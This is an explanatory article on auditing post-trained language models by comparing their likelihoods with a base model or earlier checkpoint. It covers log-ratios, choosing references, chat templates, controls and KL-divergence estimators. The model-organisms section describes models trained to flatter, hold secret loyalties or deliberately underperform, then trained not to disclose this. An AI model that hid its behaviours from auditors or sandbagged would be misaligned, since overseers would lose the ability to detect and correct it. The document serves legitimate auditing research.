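# Using a base model's likelihoods to audit a post-trained language model

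## Base models, post-training and the likelihood of a text

A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The chatbots and coding agents that people use are post-trained models, which developers make by training a base model further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and reason step by step. Both kinds of model assign a probability to any text, so an auditor with access to both can score the same text under each and see what post-training changed.

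*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment auditing as the investigation of AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. The base model provides a baseline for that investigation. If an assistant gives a certain flattering reply with probability 0.6, post-training may have taught it to flatter, or it may have picked up the habit from text people wrote. That probability alone is consistent with both explanations, but comparing it with the base model's probability for the same reply helps to tell them apart.

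### From tokens to a likelihood

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words take one token each, while words in other languages are often split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12 words of a German title by Einstein. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the context is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

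To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Scoring a text needs no generation. The auditor feeds in the finished text, reads off the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and multiplies:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The likelihood of a text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the text is an answer, the product includes only the answer's tokens, with the question as context.

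Every factor is below one, so the likelihood shrinks as the text grows, and for a page of prose it is too small to work with easily. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood. Jurafsky and Martin compare two models' log-likelihoods for a text and take the model with the higher value as the better model of that text. They warn that per-token scores are hard to compare exactly if the models have very different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. An auditor makes the same comparison to find where the two models differ, regardless of which is better.

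### How a base model becomes an assistant

In pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of tokens, many from the web. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss. The average loss over a text is the log-likelihood per token with its sign reversed, so pretraining directly increases the quantity that the auditor later measures.

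The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an example in which an early GPT model answered the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" with "The small dog crossed the road." Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), addresses this problem. Developers collect instructions with suitable responses and continue training the model on them with the same loss, computed only on the response tokens. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that these responses may be distributed differently from the pretraining text, since developers chose them to be helpful.

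Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *WildTrace* (2026) describes as training the model to assign the preferred response a higher likelihood than the other. This objective is relative, so the gap can widen even while both likelihoods fall. The preferred response can also be false. In one pair in Jurafsky and Martin, which answers the question of whether ketchup is a smoothie, the response preferred to a simple "Yes" claims that Americans call every processed food in a bottle a smoothie.

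In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward function scores them. When the rewards are verifiable, a program checks, for example, the answer to a maths problem or a formal constraint such as the presence of a required phrase. A widely used algorithm called GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and uses their relative rewards to decide which ones to favour. Wagner and Abend observe that, because the reward is given to single answers, a model would maximise it by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. In practice, developers add a penalty for distance from the pretraining distribution.

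The Allen Institute for AI has documented the full training sequence of Olmo 3, its family of open models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, maths and general knowledge, and then trained to handle longer documents. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed. For the larger thinking model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training took about 9, including repeat runs with different settings. The institute released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from the end of each stage.

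The team also deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the midtraining mix. Such a base model has already been trained on assistant-like text, so a behaviour that the base and post-trained models share may still be one that the developers taught. The order of stages also varies. Ettinger and colleagues trained some variants by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, and *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints of another open model, Apertus 1.5, with reinforcement learning before DPO. Some developers do not release their base models. For example, Qwen 3 32B, which Ettinger and colleagues use as a comparison, has no public base model.

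### The log-ratio

The log-ratio of a text is its log-likelihood under the post-trained model minus its log-likelihood under the reference model, meaning whatever model the auditor has chosen for the comparison. For an answer y to a prompt x:

log-ratio = log P_post(y | x) − log P_ref(y | x)

Take an answer of four tokens, with invented probabilities and the base model as reference.

| | Base model | Post-trained model | Log-ratio (nats) |
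|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Token 2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Token 3 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Token 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Whole answer | 0.144 | 0.762 | 1.67 |

The likelihood of this answer rises from 0.144 to 0.762 after post-training, a log-ratio of 1.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Since e^1.67 is about 5.3, the post-trained model is about 5.3 times as likely to produce the answer. A log-ratio of zero would mean no change, and a negative one would mean that post-training had made the answer less likely.

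The rows for single tokens are often more useful to an auditor than the total. Here the first and last tokens account for 1.40 of the 1.67 nats. If the last token were the name of a product, it would be the first thing to investigate. A large total can also come from many small gains. In a reply of 400 tokens, a gain of 0.01 nats on every token adds up to 4 nats, which raises the reply's likelihood by a factor of about 55 even though no single token gains much.

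The log-ratio also appears in training. DPO's loss compares the log-ratio of the preferred response with that of the rejected one, normally using the model from just before DPO as the reference.

Some auditing methods subtract logits instead of log-probabilities. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's logit difference as its logit under the fine-tuned model minus its logit under the base model, and computes it for the whole vocabulary at each position, including tokens that never appear in the text. A single logit difference doesn't show whether a token's probability changed, because softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If every logit rises by 5, every difference is 5 but no probability changes. Ranking tokens by their logit differences within one context avoids this problem, because an equal shift in every logit doesn't change the ranking.

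### What the probability is a probability of

A base model's probability for a text estimates how often such text would follow that context in the training data, not how likely the text is to be true. Jurafsky and Martin likewise point out that the training algorithm rewards predictable text and cannot enforce correctness.

Writers leave out what is obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Writers are also sometimes wrong. If a tenth of them believed the Earth was flat and wrote so, a perfect model of their text would give that claim a tenth of the probability, regardless of the evidence. The model also assigns probability to specific wordings rather than to the events they describe. "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads" report the same event, but the model divides its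 probability between the two strings, so either string may be unlikely even when the event is likely.

Post-training changes what a model's probabilities mean. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, a base model trained on faithful, complete reports of its tosses would give "heads" a probability of 0.6. A model rewarded for correct guesses should always guess heads, giving it a probability of 1. The log-ratio is then 0.51 nats, although both models have the same information about the coin. Wagner and Abend argue from cases like this that token probabilities should not be read as the probabilities of events. Their position paper reasons from what each kind of training aims at, and does not settle how closely a base model's probabilities track accuracy on a given set of questions. For an auditor, a positive log-ratio is evidence that post-training favoured a piece of text, but showing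 why it did so requires separate evidence.

### The auditor's four questions

With both models to hand, an auditor can ask:

- How far has the model moved? The usual measure is the KL divergence, an average of the log-ratio over texts drawn from one of the two models.
- What became more likely? Kocher and colleagues give the example of a model that has been through fine-tuning on documents about baking and may then favour the token "cake" even where the text has nothing to do with cakes.
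- What became less likely? Refusal training lowers some answers by design, and knowledge or behaviour that the base model shows readily may be hard to get out of its successor.
- Is its confidence still earned? Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, report that base models are typically well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right, and that post-trained models tend to be overconfident.

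The answers can differ. A model may move far from its base model when only its tone has changed, and a small average movement can hide a large change on one rare kind of prompt.

### Model organisms

Nobody has a full list of what post-training did to a commercial model, so auditors have no complete record to check their findings against. Researchers therefore test their methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. The talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the practice to mouse studies, in which scientists create a disease in the laboratory to understand it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposed the research programme because, in its view, there was almost no strong empirical evidence about AI systems that actively deceive their trainers or operators.

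Tests with known answers show that auditing is hard. In one competition that Kocher and colleagues describe, teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases, and some failed even after tens of researcher-hours. In another, auditors correctly classified one of five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and three of which were harmless decoys.

AuditBench, with 56 models, is the largest collection in this literature so far. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to have one of 14 behaviours, among them flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. For some models they used 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and for others they used 40,000 invented documents that described a model with the behaviour. Many of the models disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further, again in two ways, not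 to disclose it. This gave four models for each behaviour.

The way a behaviour was trained into a model strongly affected how easily it could be uncovered. An automated investigator with its best tool identified the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models that had received the milder training against confession. The same tool brought only modest gains on models trained on transcripts. A method's success rate therefore depends partly on the model organisms used to test it. Kocher and colleagues cite an argument that narrow fine-tuning leaves unrealistically obvious traces, and they make their own tests harder by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data.

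An organism may also fail to show its intended behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their target models displayed the intended behaviour more strongly than the model they were trained from. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench organisms, with Qwen3-14B as the control. The behaviour had to appear in more than half of the responses to trigger prompts, and the lower confidence bound on the margin over Qwen3-14B had to exceed 20 percentage points. Seven organisms passed, so an auditing method that finds nothing in one of the other six may not have missed much.

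The main set of models in AuditBench starts from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. To isolate the implanted behaviour, an auditor should therefore compare each model with this pre-finetuning checkpoint, the saved model from just before the training under audit. A comparison with the pretrained Llama would mix the implanted behaviour with the effects of Meta's own post-training.

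## Choosing the reference model and making the comparison fair

### Base model or pre-finetuning checkpoint

An auditor can compare a post-trained model with its pretrained base model to see the effect of all post-training, or with the checkpoint from just before a finetuning stage to see the effect of that stage alone. Papers often call either one "the base model", so it helps to check which weights the researchers loaded.

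Simple addition links the two comparisons. With P_pre for the probability under the checkpoint:

log P_post − log P_base = (log P_post − log P_pre) + (log P_pre − log P_base)

Suppose a company fine-tunes a developer's chat model on its own data, and a certain reply has a log-likelihood of −60 nats under the base model, −22 under the chat model and −20 under the company's version. The log-ratio against the base model is 40 nats, but 38 of them come from the developer's chat training. The log-ratio against the chat model is only the 2 nats that the company's data added. The chat model is a less useful reference for behaviour that was already present before the company's fine-tuning. If the developer had already taught the model to flatter users, the log-ratio against the chat model would stay near zero for a flattering reply.

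Most of the auditing studies used a reference that had already been through chat training. To look for hidden biases, Kocher and colleagues compared a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with the original Instruct model, which was also the starting point in AuditBench. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) call models such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct "base". In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) instead compared a pretrained base model, Gemma-2 2B, with Google's chat version.

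*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model with a reference model by their activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. An AI agent received the differences and had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The main experiments used the chat model as the reference. The researchers then repeated the test with pretrained base models for five kinds of fine-tuning, each on two models. They found no significant difference in the agent's grades, although the trace of the fine-tuning in the activations was weaker. All five kinds taught a few false facts through thousands of similar documents, which leaves an unusually strong trace. Broad chat training left little or no trace in the same study. For a subtler change, the choice of reference probably matters more than this result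 suggests.

### Instruction data inside base models

A base model may already have learned from assistant-style text. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, defines them as models that have only been pretrained, but counts midtraining as part of pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and that midtraining data often include text in instruction format.

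Ettinger and colleagues have published the composition of Olmo 3's midtraining mix. Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions, makes up 5.0 per cent, and supervised fine-tuning data from an earlier assistant, Tülu 3, makes up 1.1 per cent. Reasoning traces, many of them written by other developers' models, make up roughly another 8 per cent. The team ran midtraining with and without these data, keeping the total size the same. Including them raised the average score on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7, and the maths score from 43.1 to 48.7. The test covered capabilities and not habits such as flattery, but it shows that the data measurably changed the base model.

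Olmo 3 isn't unusual in this respect. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of Flan in the midtraining pool of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes adding question-and-answer data even earlier, in pretraining. It reports that the data was marked up with the same separator token that the chat model later uses, and that the base model gained some chat ability from it.

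Developers can also add such text unintentionally, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of them. Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of the Gemma base model one after another with layers from the chat model. When they asked an early hybrid who had trained it, it answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI". They guess that the chat layers supplied the idea of being a chatbot and the base model filled in the most familiar one from its training data.

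All of this tends to shrink the log-ratio. If midtraining has already made a stock assistant phrase likely, post-training can raise its probability only a little further. A small log-ratio against such a base model is therefore weak evidence that the phrase came from ordinary human text.

If developers publish intermediate checkpoints, the auditor can also use one from before the released base model as a reference. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) names the released Olmo 3 checkpoints from the first stage of pretraining, which ends at step 656,000 for the 32B model. Scoring a text under the checkpoint from the end of that stage, the released base model and the post-trained model shows whether the text's likelihood rose before or after post-training began. The earlier checkpoint has drawbacks as the only reference, because the log-ratio then includes everything else the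 model learned in midtraining, much of it maths and code, and because the checkpoint has only been trained on contexts of up to 8,192 tokens. Checkpoints from the middle of a run are also noisy, since their quality depends heavily on the learning rate at that point. To monitor their 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues averaged the weights of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart.

### The same tokens

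A token-by-token comparison requires both models to split the text the same way. Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, requires a shared tokenizer. The simplest check is to run the test texts through both tokenizers and compare the token IDs.

The same token number can have different meanings in two models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the developers used two reserved token numbers from the Apertus 1.0 vocabulary as new markers around tool outputs. An Apertus 1.0 model accepts these numbers without an error, but it never learned what they mean, so its probabilities for the text that follows are unreliable. The developers also excluded tool outputs from the training loss, so the new model reads them without having learned to generate them. An auditor should therefore leave them out of the score.

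Another problem is that a tokenizer may merge the end of the prompt with the start of the answer. If the prompt ends with an opening bracket and the answer begins with a quotation mark, for example, the two characters may become one token that belongs to neither side. The Apertus team added its markers because brackets merge with their neighbours into hundreds of different tokens. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026), a paper on text embeddings, describes a simple remedy: tokenize the template, the text and the instruction separately, then join the pieces. An auditor can do the same with the prompt and the answer.

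If the tokenizers do differ, only totals remain comparable. Ettinger and colleagues use bits-per-byte, which divides the negative log-likelihood of an answer by its length in bytes:

bits-per-byte = −log₂ P(y | x) / (number of UTF-8 bytes in y)

If the two models use different tokenizers, the auditor can compare their log-likelihoods per byte, because the number of bytes in an answer doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The auditor can then see which model assigns the answer a higher probability, but can no longer tell which word is responsible for the difference.

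### The same context

Both models should receive the same words before the answer, but the template that formats a chat may add text. The Llama template reprinted in *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) starts the system message with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and a current date of 26 July 2024. If the user gives no system prompt, the Apertus 1.5 template adds a default one that contains the model's name.

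If the auditor prompts the post-trained model through its template but gives the base model only the bare question, a reply that mentions July 2024 gets a large positive log-ratio, because the template has put that date in the post-trained model's prompt. With Apertus, post-training would seem to have taught the model its name, although the name was in the prompt. Reasoning settings cause a similar problem. Even with thinking switched off, the Qwen3 template in *Lend Me Your Eyes* places an empty pair of thinking markers before the answer.

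The auditor can catch such additions by decoding the final token IDs into text, including markers, and reading exactly what each model received. Giving both models the same explicit system message replaces the default one.

### The chat template

Even when both contexts contain the same words, the chat template's markers can spoil the comparison. These special tokens show where a turn begins and ends, and a base model may never have been trained on them. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developers gave the chat tokens random embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the network) before pretraining and left them unchanged until midtraining. A checkpoint from before midtraining therefore receives a random vector wherever the template has a marker. In the larger of the two models, the mismatch with ordinary tokens destabilised midtraining.

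Ettinger and colleagues measured the effect of the chat template's special tokens in short midtraining runs on the Tülu 3 data. The model scored 49.43 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with plain formatting, and 46.02 with the template written in ordinary text. With the special tokens included, the score fell to 0 because the model had started to write them in its answers and the scoring program could no longer find the result. The team removed the tokens from its midtraining data and separated the messages with blank lines. An auditor can use the same format to prompt the Olmo 3 base models.

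In a log-ratio, a template effect looks like a large total that comes almost entirely from markers. Take the answer "Paris." followed by a marker that ends the assistant's turn, with invented probabilities:

| | Base model | Post-trained model | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Full stop | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| End-of-turn marker | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 9.20 |
| Whole answer | 0.00004 | 0.846 | 9.96 |

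The post-trained model is about 21,000 times as likely to produce this answer, even though the two models' predictions for the capital of France largely agree. Without the marker, the log-ratio is 0.76 nats, and most of that comes from the full stop.

Leaving the markers out of the score does not remove their influence as context. For that, the auditor can score the post-trained model twice, once with the chat template and once with plain text, and split the difference:

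log P_post(y | chat) − log P_base(y | plain) = [log P_post(y | chat) − log P_post(y | plain)] + [log P_post(y | plain) − log P_base(y | plain)]

The first bracket is the effect of the template within one model, and the second is the difference between the models on identical input. Both are worth reporting. Dumas and colleagues found that template tokens, such as the one that ends a turn, are important to what chat training changes. Some behaviours may therefore appear only with the template, and a comparison on plain text alone would miss them.

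Published comparisons control for the template to different degrees. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studies how parts of a network take over when researchers suppress others. Its base and instruct models receive identical prompts, and the test includes only items that both answer correctly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looks for the network components that make a model agree with a user's opinion. The researchers gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B plain completions and kept the chat template for the instruct version, but they also tested the instruct model on prompts phrased like the base model's. Nine of the ten strongest components in the later group were the same in both models, with average effects of 0.118 and 0.117. The remaining difference in templates does little to weaken this result, because it would be more likely to hide a similarity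 than to create one. If the researchers had found a large difference, they could not have told whether the template or the training caused it.

### Length and numerical precision

Small per-token gains add up over a long text, so an auditor who compares flattering replies of 300 tokens with neutral replies of 50 may be measuring length. Dividing the total by the number of tokens or bytes corrects for this but dilutes a change confined to a single word. It is safest to choose texts of similar length and report the total, the average and the largest single-token values.

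Numerical precision limits how small an effect the auditor can detect. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format also commonly used to run models. Between 16 and 32, this format can represent only multiples of 0.125, so rounding can shift a logit of about 20 by up to 0.06, which is larger than a gain of 0.01 nats per token. Rounding errors partly cancel over many tokens if both models run in the same format and on the same software. If the auditor compresses the reference to 4 bits to save memory but leaves the audited model at 16, the compression changes the reference's probabilities, and averaging over more text will not remove this error. It typically appears as a faint difference on every kind of text, with no common theme. It helps to run both models at the same precision and to do the final softmax and summation in 32 bits.

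### Shared lineage

The log-ratio isolates the effect of post-training only if the reference is an ancestor of the audited model. Model names are a poor guide to this. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* includes GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode, which continues a text as a base model does, but notes that it had also been trained on human feedback.

Model merging makes it harder to identify a later model's parent. For the 32B version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice with different random seeds and averaged the two sets of weights. The merged model scored 2.9 points higher on maths than one run and 1.6 higher than the other. Later models descend from the merged weights, so a checkpoint from either run is close to their parent but not identical to it. *OLMo-Detect* describes similar averaging for the 7B, 13B and 32B versions of OLMo 2.

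An auditor can start with the developer's documentation to identify the base model. If both sets of weights are available, the layers should match in number and size, and the differences between the weights should be small. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites earlier findings that the weights of fine-tuned models stay remarkably close to those of their pretrained versions. There is no agreed threshold for how small the differences should be, so the auditor can compare them with those of a pair whose relationship is documented, ideally from the same model family. If the auditor has the wrong base model, the log-ratios on ordinary web text should include large values, both positive and negative. An unrelated model can still serve as a reference for some checks, but the log-ratio then combines the effects of post-training with those of every other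 difference between the two models.

### Controls

The first control is to score text unrelated to the suspected behaviour, in the same format and at similar lengths. If flattering replies gain 3 nats on average and neutral replies gain 2.9, post-training has probably changed the style of all replies. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can weaken this control because its traces can also appear on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 20 to 80 per cent of the top tokens recovered from unrelated web text were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. The auditor should therefore check which tokens gain likelihood on the unrelated text before subtracting its average gain as background.

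A null test runs the whole procedure on two identical copies of one model, so any difference it reports must be an error. Work by Dumas and colleagues shows why this check is useful. They used a crosscoder, a tool that learns a common dictionary of features for two models and a separate strength for each feature in each model. Most of the thousands of features it reported as existing only in the chat model were in both models. The training penalty had pushed the base model's strength for them to zero, and the false chat-only features disappeared with a different penalty.

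Kassem and colleagues ran the null test on Delta-Crosscoder, their version of this tool, with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They measured each feature's strength in one model as a share of its strength in both, so 0.5 means no difference. The values for the features meant to capture differences stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of these features affected the model's behaviour the way features from real fine-tunes did. They also claim a false-positive rate of zero across ten model organisms, but they count a false positive whenever a method fails to find the planted behaviour, which is normally called a miss. The null test is therefore better evidence that the tool doesn't invent differences, though it covers only one model.

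For log-likelihoods, the same test takes minutes. The auditor loads one model as both the audited model and the reference, and every log-ratio should be zero apart from rounding. Each copy should go through the formatting code written for its role, so that the test can detect a chat template or hidden date that only one copy receives. The test can't detect a wrong parent model or an untrained special token, because both copies have the same weights.

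Comparing identical copies also doesn't show how much any further training would have changed the model, but a comparison with a harmless fine-tune can. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a well-matched example. One model was midtrained on equal parts invented documents about animal welfare and ordinary educational web text. The control model received twice as much of the web text, 27.2 million tokens instead of 13.6 million, to keep the total the same. Both then had the same instruction tuning on 200,000 examples. The researchers did this tuning themselves because they could not reproduce the training of the official post-trained Qwen3-14B, and a comparison with that model would have mixed two training recipes.

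If both fine-tunes start from the same checkpoint, the arithmetic is convenient. Subtracting the control's log-ratio from the audited model's cancels the checkpoint:

(log P_audited − log P_pre) − (log P_control − log P_pre) = log P_audited − log P_control

When the reference is a copy of the base model fine-tuned on harmless data, any remaining difference in likelihoods between it and the audited model is due to the content of the training data, as long as the amount of data and the training settings match. An outside auditor rarely knows those settings, but training several references with different learning rates and amounts of data would at least show how much the result depends on them.

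### Checklist

1. Write down whether the reference is the pretrained base model or the pre-finetuning checkpoint, with the exact name and revision of the weights.
2. Look up what the developer put into midtraining. If there is instruction data and an earlier checkpoint exists, score that as well.
3. Compare the token numbers from both tokenizers, including the special tokens, and tokenize prompt and answer separately.
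4. Turn each model's final input back into text and look for dates, names, system prompts and thinking markers.
5. Score the post-trained model with and without its chat template, and leave the markers out of the answer's total.
6. Match the lengths of the texts, the numerical precision and the software.
7. Confirm the lineage from the documentation and, where possible, from the weights.
8. Run two identical copies through the full procedure, then unrelated text, then a harmless fine-tune if the budget allows.

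## Measuring how far the model has moved: KL divergence

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio over answers sampled from one of the two models. It gives the auditor a single number for the distance between them on a given prompt. If the post-trained model writes the answers, the definition is:

KL(post ‖ ref) = Σ P_post(y | x) × log [P_post(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)]

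The sum runs over every possible answer y to the prompt x. If the reference model writes the answers, the two models swap places:

KL(ref ‖ post) = Σ P_ref(y | x) × log [P_ref(y | x) / P_post(y | x)]

Both quantities are zero if the models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. In general they are not equal.

### Why the direction matters

Suppose a base model continues an exam question with an answer half the time and with more exam questions the other half. Post-training cuts the second kind of continuation to one in a thousand and changes nothing else. KL(post ‖ ref) is then 0.69 nats, because nearly everything the post-trained model writes was already common under the base model. KL(ref ‖ post) is 2.76 nats, because half of what the base model writes has become very unlikely. A commenter on the LessWrong post *six and a half intuitions for kl divergence* describes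 the same asymmetry, saying that a one-peaked distribution is a bad model of a two-peaked one because it misses a whole class of events, and that using the two-peaked distribution to model the one-peaked one is a much less serious mistake.

An auditor looking for new behaviour should therefore sample from the post-trained model, and one looking for lost behaviour should sample from the reference. Papers often call KL(post ‖ ref) the "reverse" KL and KL(ref ‖ post) the "forward" KL, but the names depend on what a writer takes as the target. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses them for the distance to an ideal policy that training aims for, not the distance to the starting model. It is safer to state which model produced the samples.

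### One term for each token

Nobody can add up the terms for every possible answer, since there is no limit to how many there are. But the divergence splits into one term per token, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain:

KL(post ‖ ref) = average over y from P_post of Σₜ KL(P_post(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ P_ref(· | x, y₍<t₎))

Here y₍<t₎ stands for the answer's tokens before position t. Each term compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at position t. If there are only two possible tokens, and the post-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the reference gives each 0.5, the term is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which is 0.37 nats.

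No term can be negative, so longer answers can only add to the total. If the auditor cuts off every answer at 500 tokens, the result is the divergence over the first 500 tokens, which is a lower bound on the full divergence.

### The procedure

1. Choose the prompts and record where they came from, because the result applies only to prompts of that kind.
2. Sample several complete answers to each prompt from the post-trained model, using its own unmodified probabilities (temperature 1, with no restriction to the most likely tokens).
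3. Score every answer under both models, with the controls for templates and tokens already in place.
4. Compute the log-ratio of each answer, average within each prompt, then average over the prompts.
5. Divide the standard deviation of the prompt averages by the square root of the number of prompts. This is the standard error.
6. For the other direction, sample from the reference model and subtract the log-likelihoods the other way round.

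If the estimated KL divergence has a mean of 12 nats over 200 prompts and a standard deviation of 10 nats between prompts, the standard error is 0.71 nats and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 10.6 to 13.4 nats. If the auditor took five answers to each prompt and treated all 1,000 as independent, the interval would be too narrow, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

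The sampling settings matter because the average log-ratio is a KL divergence only if the text came from the model in question. *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, warns that one common estimator does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction when the tokens come from any other source. The same is true of the plain average. On web text from some distribution D, the average log-ratio equals KL(D ‖ ref) − KL(D ‖ post). This difference shows which model predicts web text better, and it can be zero even if the two models are far apart.

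### Choosing an estimator

The procedure above uses the simplest estimator, often called k1. Two others are common in training code, and both use the ratio r = P_ref(y | x) / P_post(y | x) for an answer sampled from the post-trained model. The last column below gives each estimator's value for the four-token answer from the first worked example, whose likelihood rose from 0.144 to 0.762.

| Estimator | Formula | Properties | Example (nats) |
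|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | Unbiased, can be negative | 1.67 |
| k2 | (log r)² / 2 | Biased, never negative | 1.39 |
| k3 | r − 1 − log r | Unbiased in theory, never negative | 0.85 |

A single answer can't show which estimator is better, because the estimators approximate the divergence only when averaged over many answers. k3 has the correct average because r averages exactly 1 over samples from the post-trained model, so the added r − 1 averages to zero.

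An average of k1 can be negative even though the true divergence cannot. In an audit, this only means that the sample was too small. In training it can do harm, because the program subtracts the estimate from the reward, so a negative estimate raises the reward. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion language models, gives this as its reason for preferring an estimator that is never negative, and uses k2 because it is simple to compute.

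How much accuracy is gained by using k2 or k3 instead of k1 depends on how far apart the models are. In a small simulated problem, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found smaller errors for k2 and k3 than for k1 at small sample sizes, although k2 fell behind at large ones because of its bias. With real language models, however, Amini and colleagues found k3 less accurate than k1. They started from a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews and used DPO to make its reviews more positive. They then drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 short prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, so k3 was both noisier and too low.

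The trouble came from negative reviews, which were common before DPO and very rare after it. Suppose a review has a probability of one in a hundred under the reference and one in a million under the post-trained model, so its r is 10,000. Most samples contain no such review, so their average r is below 1 and the k3 estimate tends to be too low. The few samples that do contain one give a huge estimate. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias they saw to numerical instability in computing r. Training libraries usually apply k3 to single tokens, which keeps the ratios smaller, and the two models are often close during training. An auditor who computes ratios for whole answers, comparing a base model with a finished assistant, has neither advantage.

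Amini and colleagues recommend a fourth estimator, the Rao–Blackwellised one. It still samples answers from the post-trained model, but at each position it computes the exact KL term over the whole vocabulary. In the two-token example, k1 gives 0.59 nats in nine draws out of ten and −1.61 in the tenth, while the exact term is always 0.37. In the film-review test, this estimator reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of samples would. It takes little extra computation because the models produce all these probabilities anyway. An auditor who has both sets of weights should use this estimator, and one who can obtain only the probabilities of the sampled tokens should use k1.

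### A small divergence can hide a dangerous change

Suppose post-training raises the rate of some harmful behaviour from one in a million answers to one in a hundred, and leaves everything else in the same proportions. Sampling from the post-trained model gives:

KL(post ‖ ref) = 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 ≈ 0.08 nats

In the other direction:

KL(ref ‖ post) = 0.000001 × log(0.000001 / 0.01) + 0.999999 × log(0.999999 / 0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats

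The harmful behaviour has become 10,000 times more common, but a slight change of tone throughout a long answer can easily come to 4 nats, about 50 times as much as that behaviour contributes in the first direction. KL divergence weights a change by how often it comes up and doesn't measure how much damage it does.

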